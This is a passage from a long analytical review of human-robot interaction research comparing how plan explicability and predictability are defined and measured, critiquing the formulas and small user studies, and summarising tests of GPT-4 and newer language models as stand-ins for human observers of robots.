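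In this example, a plan's explicability at the end equals 1 − 0.001 ÷ its predictability before the first action, so the two scores rank plans in the same order. An experimenter who asked people to guess complete plans in advance, and later asked how well the plans made sense, might find a strong correlation and conclude that the two questions measured the same thing.

For an observer with one explicit model, Sreedharan and colleagues simplify explicability to something proportional to the plan's probability under that model. This ranks plans correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. Between the first and third rows of the table, the explicability score falls by one percentage point, but it would fall by nine-tenths if it were proportional to that probability. Predictability falls by almost as much as that between the same rows.

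Once the robot starts moving, predictability can rise while explicability stays the same. Suppose there are ten optimal plans, each beginning with a different action, and each of these actions also begins nine non-optimal plans. The first action has a probability of 0.1 under both models, so it does not change the observer's confidence in the known model, and explicability stays at 0.9. But only one optimal plan begins with that action, so predictability rises from 0.091 to 0.91.

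In a case like the locked corridor, a plan can be predictable without being explicable. Suppose the known model allows for a little inefficiency and gives the corridor plan a probability of one in a million. The plan's explicability is then below 0.001. But its predictability is 1 as soon as the door has locked, provided the robot can only continue to the goal, because both models then predict the same remaining actions.

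The choice of 100 feasible plans also affects the results. If the robot had 10,000 feasible plans and the same ten were optimal, predictability would still be about 0.09, but explicability would rise from 0.989 to 0.9999. This makes some sense, because a robot that avoids 9,990 bad plans gives stronger evidence of efficiency than one that avoids 90. But people are unlikely to count all the bad plans a robot could have followed.

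People may not count similar good options separately. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) recruited 80 people to choose routes round an obstacle on a grid and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group could go left or right by equally short routes, and 47.5% chose left. The other group had two extra routes on the right, both similar to the original right-hand route. Noisy rationality treats these as separate options and predicts that only 23% would go left, but 41% of the 37 people in this group did. They seem to have thought of the choice mainly as left or right.

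Participants in this study chose their own routes rather than predicting a robot's, but observers may group similar plans in the same way. If nine of the ten optimal plans went right by nearly identical routes and one went left, the formula would give the left-hand plan a predictability of 0.091. An observer who thought the robot equally likely to go left or right would give it 0.451.

### Three small user studies

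Sreedharan and colleagues tested three consequences of their account in the 2020 version. The first is that a suboptimal plan is less explicable when the robot had more good alternatives. Suppose there are again 100 feasible plans, with the same priors and a β of 1, and the robot follows a plan that costs 2 more than the best one. If all the other plans cost far more, its explicability is 0.991. If 20 of them cost only 1 more than the best plan, its explicability drops to 0.935. A score based only on how much more the robot's plan costs than the best one would be the same in both cases.

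In the first study, each participant rated their surprise in two such scenarios on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 35 responses, the researchers excluded one from a person who had taken part in a pilot and filtered out another 12, leaving 22. The average rating was 8.23 when there were more good alternatives and 7.59 when there were fewer (p = 0.04).

This agrees with the account, but the evidence is weak. The researchers discarded more than a third of the responses, and the p-value was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. People were very surprised in both scenarios, so the alternatives made a fairly small difference. Good alternatives also make a plan both less explicable and harder to guess in advance, so higher surprise ratings could reflect either property.

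The second study tested the claim that a plan can be explicable whether it fits one explicit model or several. Two separate groups gave ratings on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 32 of 34 responses from one group and 31 of 35 from the other. The average ratings were 2.22 and 1.87, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.4).

A p-value cannot show that there was probably no difference, which is how Sreedharan and colleagues interpreted this one. This p-value means that if there were no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 40% of such studies. A small study can easily miss a real difference. If the test was two-sided, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, so the results are compatible with no difference or with a gap of more than a point.

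To show that two averages are practically equal, researchers need to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Bobu and colleagues also got a p-value of 0.4 when they compared people's choices with their own model, which treats similar routes partly as one option. They then ran an equivalence test, but it could rule out only discrepancies equivalent to more than about 16 percentage points in the share of people who went left, so even this test did not show a very close match.

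The third study tested whether inexplicable plans are also illegible by asking two groups what the robot's goal was. In one group, 27 of 30 people chose neither of the two goals the researchers had named. In the other, 28 of 31 identified the goal as delivering coffee. This result, the clearest of the three, suggests that people consider possibilities beyond those they are given.

It does not support the more specific assumption that people then expect the robot to act at random. Someone who answers "neither" may think the robot is efficiently pursuing a third goal. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask what the robot would do next, which would also have tested predictability. None of the three studies asked this, because the researchers chose not to test properties they considered already established. The IJCAI version leaves out the studies, describes them as preliminary, and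 calls for further work to validate the account in more general settings.

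## Why did the first measure of explicability also capture predictability?

To use the Bayesian account, a researcher has to write down the models of the robot that an observer might have. Five years before that account appeared, Zhang and colleagues wanted to score plans without knowing any of those models, so they asked people what each action was for. They used the answers to create the first measures of explicability and predictability for task plans. The two measures overlap, partly because of their formulas and partly because saying what an action is for often involves guessing what comes next.

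### Replacing expectations with labels

The planner's objective was to minimise this sum:

cost of the robot's plan + α × distance between that plan and the plan the observer expects

The weight α sets how much matching expectations matters relative to cost. The planner can compute the cost from the robot's own model, but the distance depends on the observer's model, which is hidden. Zhang and colleagues assumed they could estimate the distance from labels alone. They based this on the idea, drawn from psychological research, that observers make sense of a plan by attaching tasks to its actions.

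The researchers first draw up a list of tasks. As the plan unfolds, the observer gives each action a current label for the task it serves and a next label for the task they expect to follow. In the general scheme, either label can name several tasks or none. An action with no current label is inexplicable. A blank next label can mean that the observer doesn't know which task comes next or that no tasks remain.

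For the experiments, the researchers allowed at most one task per label and calculated two ratios:

θ = actions with a current label ÷ N

β = steps with a current label and a correct next label ÷ (N + 1)

Here θ (theta) is the explicability score, β is the predictability score (unrelated to the rationality coefficient β in the previous section), and N is the number of actions in the plan. β covers one more step than θ because the observer also makes a prediction before the robot moves, and the start has its own current label.

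A next label is correct if it matches the current label of the first later action with a different current label. It is also correct if the observer leaves the next label blank at the current step and every later one. Without this second rule, observers would be marked wrong during a plan's last task for correctly predicting that no other task would follow.

### A rover changes course

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a rover on a grid of nine cells. The rover has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two marked locations, and the observer knows this. The available task labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". They describe how a person might label the first four actions. The last two columns below show the results of applying their formulas to those labels.

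| Step | What the rover does | Current label | Next label | Counts towards θ? | Counts towards β? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Has not moved yet | Start | Collect | Not included | Yes |
| 1 | Moves to a cell with a resource | Collect | Store | Yes | No |
| 2 | Loads the resource | Collect | Store | Yes | No |
| 3 | Moves next to a marked location | Observe | Store | Yes | No |
| 4 | Moves back again | None | None | No | No |

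Over these steps, θ is 3/4 and β is 1/5. The observer correctly predicted that the rover would begin by collecting something, but then expected it to go to the storage area right beside it.

At step 1, the rover has not collected anything. The observer labels the move "collect" because they think the rover is about to load the resource, so the label contains a small prediction. An observer who could not tell where the rover was heading would leave the label blank. This would lower the explicability score, even if the move could have begun several plans that the observer would have accepted.

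Step 3 has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues call this move "unexpected" because the observer thought the rover would store the resource. The observer can still explain the move as part of a trip to the marked location, so it counts fully towards explicability. The rover then turns back without observing anything, which shows that the explanation was wrong, but the move keeps its label and still counts fully. If explicability is closeness to what the observer expected, this move should have lowered the score.

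### How the formulas overlap

An action can count towards β only if it has a current label. There are N × θ such actions, and the start adds one more step, so

β ≤ (N × θ + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

If a plan has ten actions and the observer can label six of them, θ is 0.6 and β cannot exceed 7/11, or about 0.64, however well the observer predicts what the robot will do. A low β does not limit θ in the same way. An observer who labelled all ten actions but mispredicted the next task every time would give the plan a θ of 1 and a β of 0.

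Because of this ceiling, no set of labels can score a 16-move plan as both inexplicable and highly predictable, yet the corridor plan is inexplicable and, once the door has locked, fully predictable. If an observer leaves all 16 moves blank because the detour makes no sense to them, θ is 0 and β is at most 1/17. If they label the moves because each one brings the robot nearer to the exit, β can rise, but θ rises with it and the detour looks explicable.

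The ceiling could mislead someone who wants a plan that is hard to foresee. Zhang and colleagues suggest that defence planners could confuse an enemy by minimising both scores. Because of the ceiling, a plan with a very low θ automatically has a low β. But if a convoy took a road that made no sense and had no side exits, an enemy could be baffled by the choice and still predict where the convoy would come out.

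A single inexplicable action can also make earlier predictions count as wrong. Suppose a rover makes ten moves. The observer labels the first four "collect" and correctly expects "store" next. The fifth move is a pointless step, which the observer leaves blank, and the last five are all "store". For each of the first four moves, the next action with a different label is the blank one, so the prediction counts as wrong. Only the predictions at the start and at the last five moves count as correct, which gives a θ of 0.9 and a β of 6/11, or about 0.55. If the fifth move had been a useful part of collecting, both scores would have been 1.

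Now suppose a less perceptive observer gives the same current labels but, once the rover has started moving, cannot predict what it will do next. They leave every next label blank. Under the formula, an unbroken run of blanks up to the end of the plan means that no tasks remain, so all nine of their labelled moves count as correctly predicted. Their β is 10/11, or 0.91, compared with 0.55 for the observer who foresaw the storing.

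If an observer can say what every action is for but never names a next task, even at the start, both θ and β are 1. More generally, an observer who leaves all the next labels blank always reaches the ceiling exactly, so β adds no information to θ. A separate label for "nothing left to do" would prevent this, but the ceiling would remain.

These problems remained in the published version of the paper, which appeared in 2017 at ICRA, a major robotics conference. Zhang and colleagues kept both formulas and wrote that the two measures are "correlated by definition".

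### Teaching a planner to label its own plans

A robot cannot ask a person to label every plan it considers, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the labels. They used a *conditional random field*, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together, so each action's label can depend on its neighbours' labels. The input for each action included the kind of action and the resulting state, such as the positions of the rover, the resources and the storage area. They chose a simple version that directly links each label only to those beside it. They acknowledged that it was not well suited to spotting a rover going back and forth, because that pattern extends over several states.

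The simplest way to use the trained model is to generate several plans, predict their labels and choose the plan with the best score. The researchers also built the scores into FastForward, an existing planner that searches step by step:

1. From the current state, the planner lists every state it can reach with one action.
2. For each of these, it sketches the rest of the plan by solving a simplified version of the problem.
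3. It joins the sketch to the actions chosen so far, and the trained model labels the result.
4. It calculates θ and β from the labels and combines them with an estimate of the remaining cost.
5. If the best new state scores better than any before it, the planner continues from there and drops the alternatives. Otherwise it keeps them all and searches further.

The robot may not be able to carry out the sketched part, so the model has less information for labelling it. The explicability of an early action can therefore depend on a rough guess about later actions.

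### An ambiguous move counts as inexplicable

The researchers first tested the method in simulation, on a four-by-four grid with up to three resources, storage areas and observation points. They gave the rover secret extra locations to visit so that it would behave oddly. A program, rather than human participants, supplied the "true" labels by following a few rules, and these rules added another overlap between the measures.

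Under the first rule, an action gets a current label only if it shortens the remaining plan for the goal the observer knows about. The program then labels the action according to the nearest target. If targets tie, it leaves the label blank, and the researchers call such an action "unclear and hence interpreted as inexplicable".

For example, an empty rover might take a step that brings it closer to both a resource and an observation point that are equally far away. The step could be part of an optimal plan, and an observer might have expected that step, but they can't yet tell which task the rover will do first. This uncertainty about how the plan will continue is a matter of predictability, but the program marks it as a failure of explicability. The program also leaves the next label blank whenever the current label is blank, so the same tie lowers both scores.

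The general scheme could handle this better, because an observer could label the step both "collect" and "observe". To simplify the simulation, however, the researchers limited each action to one task. They reported that single labels were also more convenient for human participants.

The first rule has a different problem because it scores each action from the robot's current position, regardless of whether the robot should have been there. In the tiled room, with reaching the goal as the only task, the corridor plan would lose credit only for its first move, through the door. Each of the other 15 moves shortens the remaining route, so θ would be 15/16, or 0.94. A robot that took one step the wrong way and then went straight to the goal would make six moves and score 5/6, or 0.83. The rule rates a route four times the necessary length as more explicable than a route with one small mistake.

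In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues thought a planner was unlikely to raise its scores by padding a plan with redundant actions, because people label actions in context and would probably give a pointless action no label. This reasoning works well for a robot that spins on the spot, but less well for the corridor, where every extra move makes sense in context once the robot has gone through the door. The cost term in the planner's objective still penalizes such a route, but the explicability score hardly does.

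Judging actions from the current position suits predictability, but explicability should depend on the whole plan, including the decision to enter the corridor.

### What the simulation showed

The researchers trained the labelling model on 1,000 simulated plans with one to three secret stops and tested it on plans with up to six. Its estimates of θ and β were generally between 50% and 150% of the true values, which the researchers considered effective. At that accuracy, a true score of 0.6 could be estimated as anything from 0.3 to 0.9. This range is wide for judging a single plan, but it can be good enough for choosing between plans that differ a lot.

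The next test used the model's predicted scores to choose among 20 candidate plans. With few secret stops, these choices were about as good as random ones, but they became better than random as the number of stops grew. The difference in explicability was statistically significant in every condition except the one with at most one stop. The difference in predictability was significant in only three of the six conditions.

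The researchers then compared the modified FastForward planner with the ordinary one in six trials of 100 problems each. They used only problems where the ordinary planner's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85, so the results apply to plans with room for improvement.

When the planner optimised only explicability, that score improved significantly in every trial, while predictability improved less clearly. When it optimised only predictability, both scores improved significantly in every trial. Zhang and colleagues say this is expected from the formulas. Because of the ceiling, a planner cannot raise β very far without making more actions explicable, but it can raise θ without making the next task easier to foresee.

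Since a program wrote the labels, these results do not show whether people find the same plans both explicable and predictable. The two scores would have risen together to some extent even if people's judgments of the two properties were unrelated.

The improvement required only slightly longer plans. The researchers put the increase at about 10% when the planner optimised predictability. Their figures for the six trials range from less than 1% to 12%, with an average of 6.5%. In the trial with the largest increase, the average plan grew from 22.4 steps to 25.

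### Thirteen people and a tower of blocks

In the test with people, a physical robot built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same to the participants, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers, and heavy blocks took it more effort to lift. It might leave a heavy block in place and build on top of it, or take more steps to avoid lifting one. This could look odd to someone who thought all the blocks were alike.

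The researchers wrote and labelled plans for 23 problems with towers three blocks high, then swapped the names of the blocks to produce about 15,000 training examples. They then made eight new problems, with towers of three to five blocks, choosing situations where the robot was likely to seem inexplicable. For each problem they filmed one plan from a planner that only minimised cost and one from the modified planner.

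Thirteen people watched the videos, labelled the actions and rated each plan's comprehensibility from 1 to 10. The modified planner's plans had an average explicability score of 0.98 and an average rating of 9.65, compared with 0.78 and 6.92 for the cost-minimising planner's plans. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and large for a model that learned from only 23 distinct plans.

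The researchers also checked whether the label scores agreed with the ratings, using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently items vary together (1 is perfect consistency). Alpha was 0.78 for the modified planner's plans and 0.67 for the others. If the label score and the rating were the only two items and both were standardised, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.64 and 0.50. The labels and ratings were therefore considerably related but far from interchangeable.

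Zhang and colleagues concluded that their measure captures how people interpret a robot's plans. Their results support this for comprehension, but less so for expectations, because nobody said beforehand what they thought the robot would do, and a plan's comprehensibility rating may not reflect whether the person had expected it.

The only task label in this experiment was "building tower". Participants knew that the robot was building a tower, so labelling an action meant deciding whether it helped build it. A participant could answer yes for every action without knowing which of several identical-looking blocks the robot would pick up next.

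With only one label, there was also no next task to predict. If the researchers had calculated β anyway, leaving the next labels blank, it would have been at its ceiling for every plan. For a plan of ten actions, a θ of 0.78 would have given a β of 0.80, and a θ of 0.98 a β of 0.98. The modified planner would have appeared to produce more predictable plans, although no one had made any predictions.

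In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues say they tested only explicability because they had limited access to participants. They expected the conclusions to apply to predictability too, since the two measures were correlated by definition. The upper limit that explicability (θ) places on predictability (β) doesn't justify this expectation. Inexplicable actions keep β low, but when θ is high, β can take almost any value. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether the modified planner made the robot easier to predict.

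### Being able to label an action and having expected it

In the best-known criticism of the measure, a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, they write that the labelling approach "arguably conflates explicability with predictability". They reason that an observer who can assign tasks to the individual actions in a plan would not necessarily have expected that plan. Four of the survey's five authors had also worked on the original paper.

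Step 3 of the rover example is a case of this, but it shows only that a label requires less than an expectation does. The measure also captures predictability because of how people arrive at labels. An observer who has seen only the actions so far often has to guess where a move is leading before they can say what it is for. Their label then depends on whether they can tell what the robot is about to do, as well as on whether they find the move reasonable.

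The measure depends on the assumption that when a robot does not behave as people expect, they will be unable to attach task labels to some of its actions. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) state this assumption in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*. If it were always true, a missing label would be a reliable sign of a failed expectation. The rover's third action is a counterexample, and it comes from the paper whose measure Zakershahrak and Zhang adopted.

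In their own study, Zakershahrak and Zhang used only θ, not task names. A person directed a simulated robot around a disaster site, and after each robot action the system asked whether the action made sense. This avoids the problem with ties, because people can find an action sensible without knowing which of two tasks it serves. But they can also find an action sensible after seeing it, even if they didn't expect it.

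Fisac and colleagues read explicability as the existence of some way to reach the goal. They cite a short workshop paper, *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning* by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, which presented θ without β. Their reading is understandable, because an observer may be able to attach a task to almost any action that could still lead to the goal. But it doesn't fit the rover's fourth action, which gets no label even though the rover can easily finish the job from there. In practice, the labels seem to require more than a possible way to finish the job, but less than a match with what the observer expected.

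### The case for using labels

The main argument for labels is that researchers often don't have the observer's model, which they would need to measure the distance between a robot's plan and the expected one. That model may also differ in form from the robot's. For instance, the rover has to plan which resource to pick up, while the person watching may think only in terms of "collecting".

Labels also show how people interpret a movement, which the movement alone may not reveal. Zhang and colleagues compare a robot carrying a cup with one that follows the same path carrying a knife. People in the room would distinguish the two, but a measure based only on the shape of the path could not.

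Chakraborti and colleagues grant that the approach can account for people's limits as planners, since a person who fails to see the point of a complicated but optimal plan will leave its actions blank. A formula that assumes a perfectly rational observer would miss this. They are less sure that a model trained on many people's feedback will suit any particular person, because people's expectations about tasks can vary widely.

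The original researchers also aimed only to produce plans closer to what people expect. For that purpose, an overlap between the two scores may not matter much. A factory manager who wants a robot to distract workers less may be satisfied with any score that helps make the robot seem less strange. The overlap matters more to someone who wants to know which property has improved, or who needs workers to anticipate the robot's next move.

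Later work by some of the same researchers kept labels for a narrower purpose. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend labels for cases where the robot has no access to the observer's model, and call the labelling model a proxy for explicability. They measure inexplicability as the share of actions without a label, which is 1 − θ, and do not use β.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) dropped the task names as well. People marked each action as explicable or inexplicable based on whether it matched what they expected in the context of the plan. The researchers then trained a model to predict the share of explicable actions from the plan's distance to the nearest expected plan. They measured this distance by comparing the two plans' actions, the links between those actions, and the states the plans passed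 through.

This is closer to the definition of explicability, and an observer no longer has to name the task an action serves. But it requires a model of what people expect, and Zhang and colleagues had introduced labels to avoid needing one. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that designers can build such a model for places like factories and homes, which usually have clear conventions about how to do a job.

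## When people rate a plan, are they reporting what they expected?

The people who marked actions for Kulkarni and colleagues had already seen the robot's plan, so they may have approved of an action without having expected it.

### Four questions about one action

Suppose an office worker asks a robot for a laptop and a cup of coffee. The robot's tray has room for both, but it sets off with the laptop alone and leaves the coffee on the counter. A researcher could ask the worker to score this action out of 10 in at least four ways, with answers such as these:

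| Question | What it measures | Score | The worker's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves: how likely is it to take only the laptop? | Prior expectation | 1 | One trip would be quicker |
| Would you want it to take only the laptop? | Preference | 4 | The laptop is more urgent, but the coffee will get cold |
| As it leaves: is it clear what the robot is doing? | Comprehension | 7 | It is bringing the laptop, though it's odd to leave the coffee |
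| After both deliveries: does what it did make sense? | Justification found afterwards | 9 | The coffee might have spilled on the laptop |

Only the first score measures how well the action matched the worker's expectations. The last score can be high even if the worker's explanation is wrong. For example, the robot may have left the coffee behind because it failed to recognize the cup.

If a researcher asks "Was this action explicable?", the worker has to decide which of the four questions to answer. Asking afterwards what the worker had expected is clearer, but the answer is unreliable because of hindsight bias: people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it.

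### Wanting and expecting

In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. The residents may not want the noise, or they may assume that nobody would design a robot to clean at odd hours. The robot should stay quiet in either case, so its planner may not need to distinguish between these reasons. An experimenter does, because people asked what they expect may say what they want instead. Chakraborti and colleagues call the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues "noticeably susceptible" to this problem. Three of the survey's authors had worked on the Kulkarni experiments.

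Preferences and expectations differ most obviously when a robot repeatedly does something people dislike. If a robot vacuum has woken a resident at three every morning for a week, the resident will expect it to happen again tonight but won't want it to. A low rating would then reflect annoyance rather than surprise. If an engineer used such ratings to reschedule the cleaning, the resident would be happier but would be surprised the first night the vacuum didn't wake them.

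People can also understand one version of a robot better than another without liking it more. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 20 people shared control with a robot that guessed their goal and signalled that guess through its movements. They correctly identified the robot's guess in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderate signalling and 99% with strong signalling. Their average ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 3.90 to 6.70 and then 8.35. Their ratings of how well it collaborated rose from 4.25 to 7.00, then stayed almost the same at 6.95. Some participants found the strong signalling too assertive.

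### Three distances from an expected plan

To predict people's ratings, Kulkarni and colleagues treated every optimal plan in their model of people's expectations as an expected plan, and compared the robot's plan with the nearest one. The robot's score therefore doesn't fall when people would accept ten plans instead of one, so this measure is less likely than a probability to also capture predictability.

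They compared the two plans in three ways:

- **Action distance** is 1 − (actions in both plans ÷ actions in either plan). Each distinct action counts once, and order does not matter.
- **Causal link distance** applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and the next action, which depends on that fact.
- **State sequence distance** compares the two plans' states after each step. The distance between two states is 1 − (facts in both ÷ facts in either). The result is the average over the steps of the longer plan, and any step without a counterpart in the shorter plan counts as 1.

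One of their examples, a self-driving car changing lanes, shows how these work. The car makes three sideways moves to the left. People expect it to indicate first, but it turns the indicator on only after moving over. To keep the calculation short, suppose a state records only the car's position and whether the indicator is on.

| Step | State in the expected plan | State in the car's plan | Distance |
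|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old lane, indicator on | One third across, indicator off | 1 |
| 2 | One third across, indicator on | Two thirds across, indicator off | 1 |
| 3 | Two thirds across, indicator on | New lane, indicator off | 1 |
| 4 | New lane, indicator on | New lane, indicator on | 0 |

The state sequence distance is 3/4, or 0.75. The action distance is 0, because both plans contain the same two distinct actions, so this measure cannot detect the mistake. The expected plan has three causal links: the indicator allows the first sideways move, which allows the second, which allows the third. The car's plan has only the last two, so the causal link distance is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

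The state sequence distance also depends on how much detail the designer puts in the model. If each state included eight more facts that never changed, such as the positions of parked cars, the distance would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 even though the car drove the same way.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained regression models on these distances, and the best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in plans' scores (the share of actions marked explicable) in a study of simulated cars and 75% in a study of a delivery robot. A linear model accounted for only 54% and 31%. The researchers present these figures as a measure of how well the models fit, not as accuracy on new plans. Random forests can fit their training data very closely, so the model might do less well on new plans.

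The planner used these predictions to search for explicable plans. A single late action can lower a plan's score, as when a car parks and then turns on its indicator, so the planner kept searching for better plans within a cost limit after it found the first one.

### What a car should do

In the car study, 20 licensed drivers assessed 40 plans for 16 driving problems. Each driver assessed eight plans, except one who assessed seven, and four drivers assessed each plan. The researchers told the drivers the car's starting point and goal. The drivers then watched a simulation of the plan and afterward marked its actions.

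The researchers also needed a model of what people expected, and they built it from the same drivers' answers to eight questions. Most of these questions asked what the car "should" do. All 20 drivers agreed that it should signal before changing lanes, and 16 agreed that it should otherwise keep to the centre of its lane. The researchers left out two questions that divided the drivers almost evenly. For a question about four-way stops, their tally shows 15 votes for waiting until the junction is clear, but they built the model as though most drivers had chosen the other answer, to go when it is the car's turn.

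"Should" can express either an expectation or a rule. "The train should be here by noon" is a prediction, while "you should signal before you change lanes" tells a driver what to do. People can agree with the second sentence even if they don't expect other drivers to signal. The drivers' answers may therefore describe good driving rather than what they thought a self-driving car would do. If they marked the car's actions by the same standard, the distances would predict the marks well even if neither the distances nor the marks had much to do with expectation.

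For the test, ten people marked plans for 13 new problems. On all 13, they gave the explicable planner's plan a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan. In six cases the more explicable plan cost no more, so the planner only had to choose the right one among the lowest-cost plans. In the other seven it had to accept a higher cost.

In the delivery study, Fetch, the mobile robot from earlier examples, carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The lowest-cost plan was to carry everything together, but a cup could tip over and spill on a device. An expert wrote the model of what people expected, giving risky actions a high cost. Two people marked each training plan, giving 40 examples. Nine others then marked illustrated plans for eight new problems. They also scored the explicable plans higher, although these always cost more because the robot had to make extra trips.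 Plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices scored lowest.

Hardly anyone wants a robot to balance coffee on their laptop, but people who think of robots as efficient and rather careless might well expect it. The low scores could therefore reflect surprise, disapproval or both. Kulkarni and colleagues did not ask anyone for a prediction before showing the plan, so the scores can't be used to separate these explanations. People did give higher scores to plans that follow a reasonable model of good behaviour. That finding is useful to car designers, even if it doesn't show that passengers expected what the car did.

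### Questions that supply the expectation

Another way to find out whether a plan is explicable is to define the word and ask people to apply it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati did this in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, a study of whether a robot could use a language model to predict how a person would see its plan. They wrote 20 situations, covering four kinds of behaviour in each of five settings. The behaviours were explicable, predictable, legible and obfuscatory (hiding the robot's goal). One hundred people took part, 20 for each setting.

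Each situation described the robot, its goal and its plan, and defined the behaviour in question. Participants usually answered yes or no to whether the plan fitted the definition, then chose a reason from three options. The definition of explicability began with what the observer expects, but added that behaviour is inexplicable if some actions seem unnecessary. Participants could apply the second part without having expected anything.

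In one item, a robot crosses a four-by-four grid. Readers are told that they expect it to go down three squares and then right two. They then read about a different route, seven moves long, and must say whether they would find it explicable. They can reach the intended answer, "no", just by comparing the two described routes. The item therefore tests whether they can apply a definition, and can't show what they would have expected the robot to do.

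Even so, 8 of the 20 participants did not give the intended answer, possibly because the item also mentions blockades in the robot's way and asks participants to imagine that they don't know about them. Someone who has just read about the blockades has a good reason to accept the detour.

Participants gave the intended answer 44% of the time on the five explicability items and 83% of the time on the predictability items. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%. Verma and colleagues concluded that people could answer the questions correctly, but they based this on the averages for each setting, which ranged from 69% to 74%. Those averages combine all four kinds of behaviour, so the poor results for explicability are not visible in them.

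The most revealing item is about Fetch tucking in its arms and crouching before it picks up a block and moves. Researchers have often used this as an example of behaviour that puzzles people, but only 6 of the 20 participants called the plan inexplicable. Participants were then told that it was inexplicable and asked why, and 17 of the 20 chose the intended reason, that tucking in the arms seemed unnecessary. So at least 11 people had accepted the plan and then picked a reason for finding it inexplicable.

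The other two options were that picking up the block seemed unnecessary and that no plan is explicable, so the participants had little choice. Still, their answers show how easily a researcher can get people to justify a judgment they did not make. A question such as "Why did the robot's plan make sense?" could similarly lead people to explain why a plan made sense when they had not judged that it did.

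Another group of items compared a small, empty grid with a version that had obstacles, which left the robot only one possible plan. People answered separate questions about which version was designed to be explicable, legible or predictable, but by all three definitions the better design was the one that allowed a single plan, or as few as possible. The share of people who chose the single-plan grid was 55% for "explicable", 85% for "legible" and 90% for "predictable". The explanation generated by GPT-4, the main language model in the study, was that the empty grid was not explicable because the robot's path was "not easily predictable". People's agreement with this explanation averaged 4.35 out of 5, the highest for any of GPT-4's explanations of explicability.

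### Testing GPT-4 as a substitute observer

On the plain versions of the 20 situations, GPT-4's results were close to people's. The gap between the two distributions was 0.04 on a statistical test that ranges from 0 to 1. This test compares overall patterns, so it does not show that GPT-4 and the participants agreed on the same items. To agree with people on explicability, GPT-4 would also have had to disagree often with the researchers' own answers.

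Verma and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the observer could not see the robot, and added the option "Can't say". GPT-4 failed to choose it in 19 of the 20 situations. It also did worse when the robot wore a label such as "Explicable Agent" that the observer could not read. In a third test, it often changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question ten times, but they used the highest setting for randomness, where some inconsistency is to be expected.

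To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers showed 20 new participants a video of Fetch moving left with a block. When the video was too blurred to follow, 75% chose "Can't say" and the rest chose "No". The participants did better than GPT-4, but this result came from only one of the 20 situations.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with people on separate scales for how desirable and how surprising a robot's behaviour was. Separate scales distinguish preference from expectation. In one scenario, a robot nurse brings tea to a man with high blood pressure who has asked for a second coffee. This might surprise the man but seem desirable to his doctor. GPT-4's ratings of robots had a correlation of 0.86 with people's on each scale, where 1 would mean that both put the behaviours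 in the same order.

GPT-4 did much worse at predicting how ratings change when a robot acts instead of a person. For changes in surprise, the correlation was only 0.03, because the model tended to give the same score to robots and people. This is a serious weakness if GPT-4 is to stand in for human observers, since explicability depends on what people believe about robots in particular.

The version of GPT-4 that could process video also described only half of the researchers' clips correctly. When a robot moved or chose its path inefficiently, the model described the robot as having succeeded without mentioning the inefficiency.

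### How newer models do

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. They used standard stories about false beliefs, along with new versions containing the kinds of changes that had misled an earlier model, GPT-3. The reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to these changes. De Haan and colleagues think this is because the models are better at finding the correct solution, not because they have a new way of reasoning about minds.

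*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that leading models match people on many tests of this kind, but simple changes to the format can still disrupt their performance. Models that correctly describe what someone believes also do not always act on that description, which matters if a robot uses it to choose a plan.

Better reasoning should help more with questions that have a correct answer, such as what a person can know about a robot they cannot see, than with judging how surprised someone would be by a detour. In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings agreed less with people's when they asked it to reason step by step, and suggested that people base such ratings on intuition rather than logic. The finding may not hold for models trained to reason.

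A more recent study found a problem with ratings of strangeness, which are close to what a researcher studying explicability might ask for. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), five models read transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot and estimated how each person had felt. Their estimates of enjoyment correlated with the people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. For how comfortable or strange the conversation had felt, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to get this backwards.

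Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the models confused engagement with comfort. In a live trial, four people talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The participants and the model both rated the participants' enjoyment at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The participants rated the strangeness of the conversation at 3.5, but the model rated it at only 1.25. The participants enjoyed a conversation they also found odd, so their high enjoyment score was weak evidence that the conversation was what they expected. The trial was very small, and newer models might do better.

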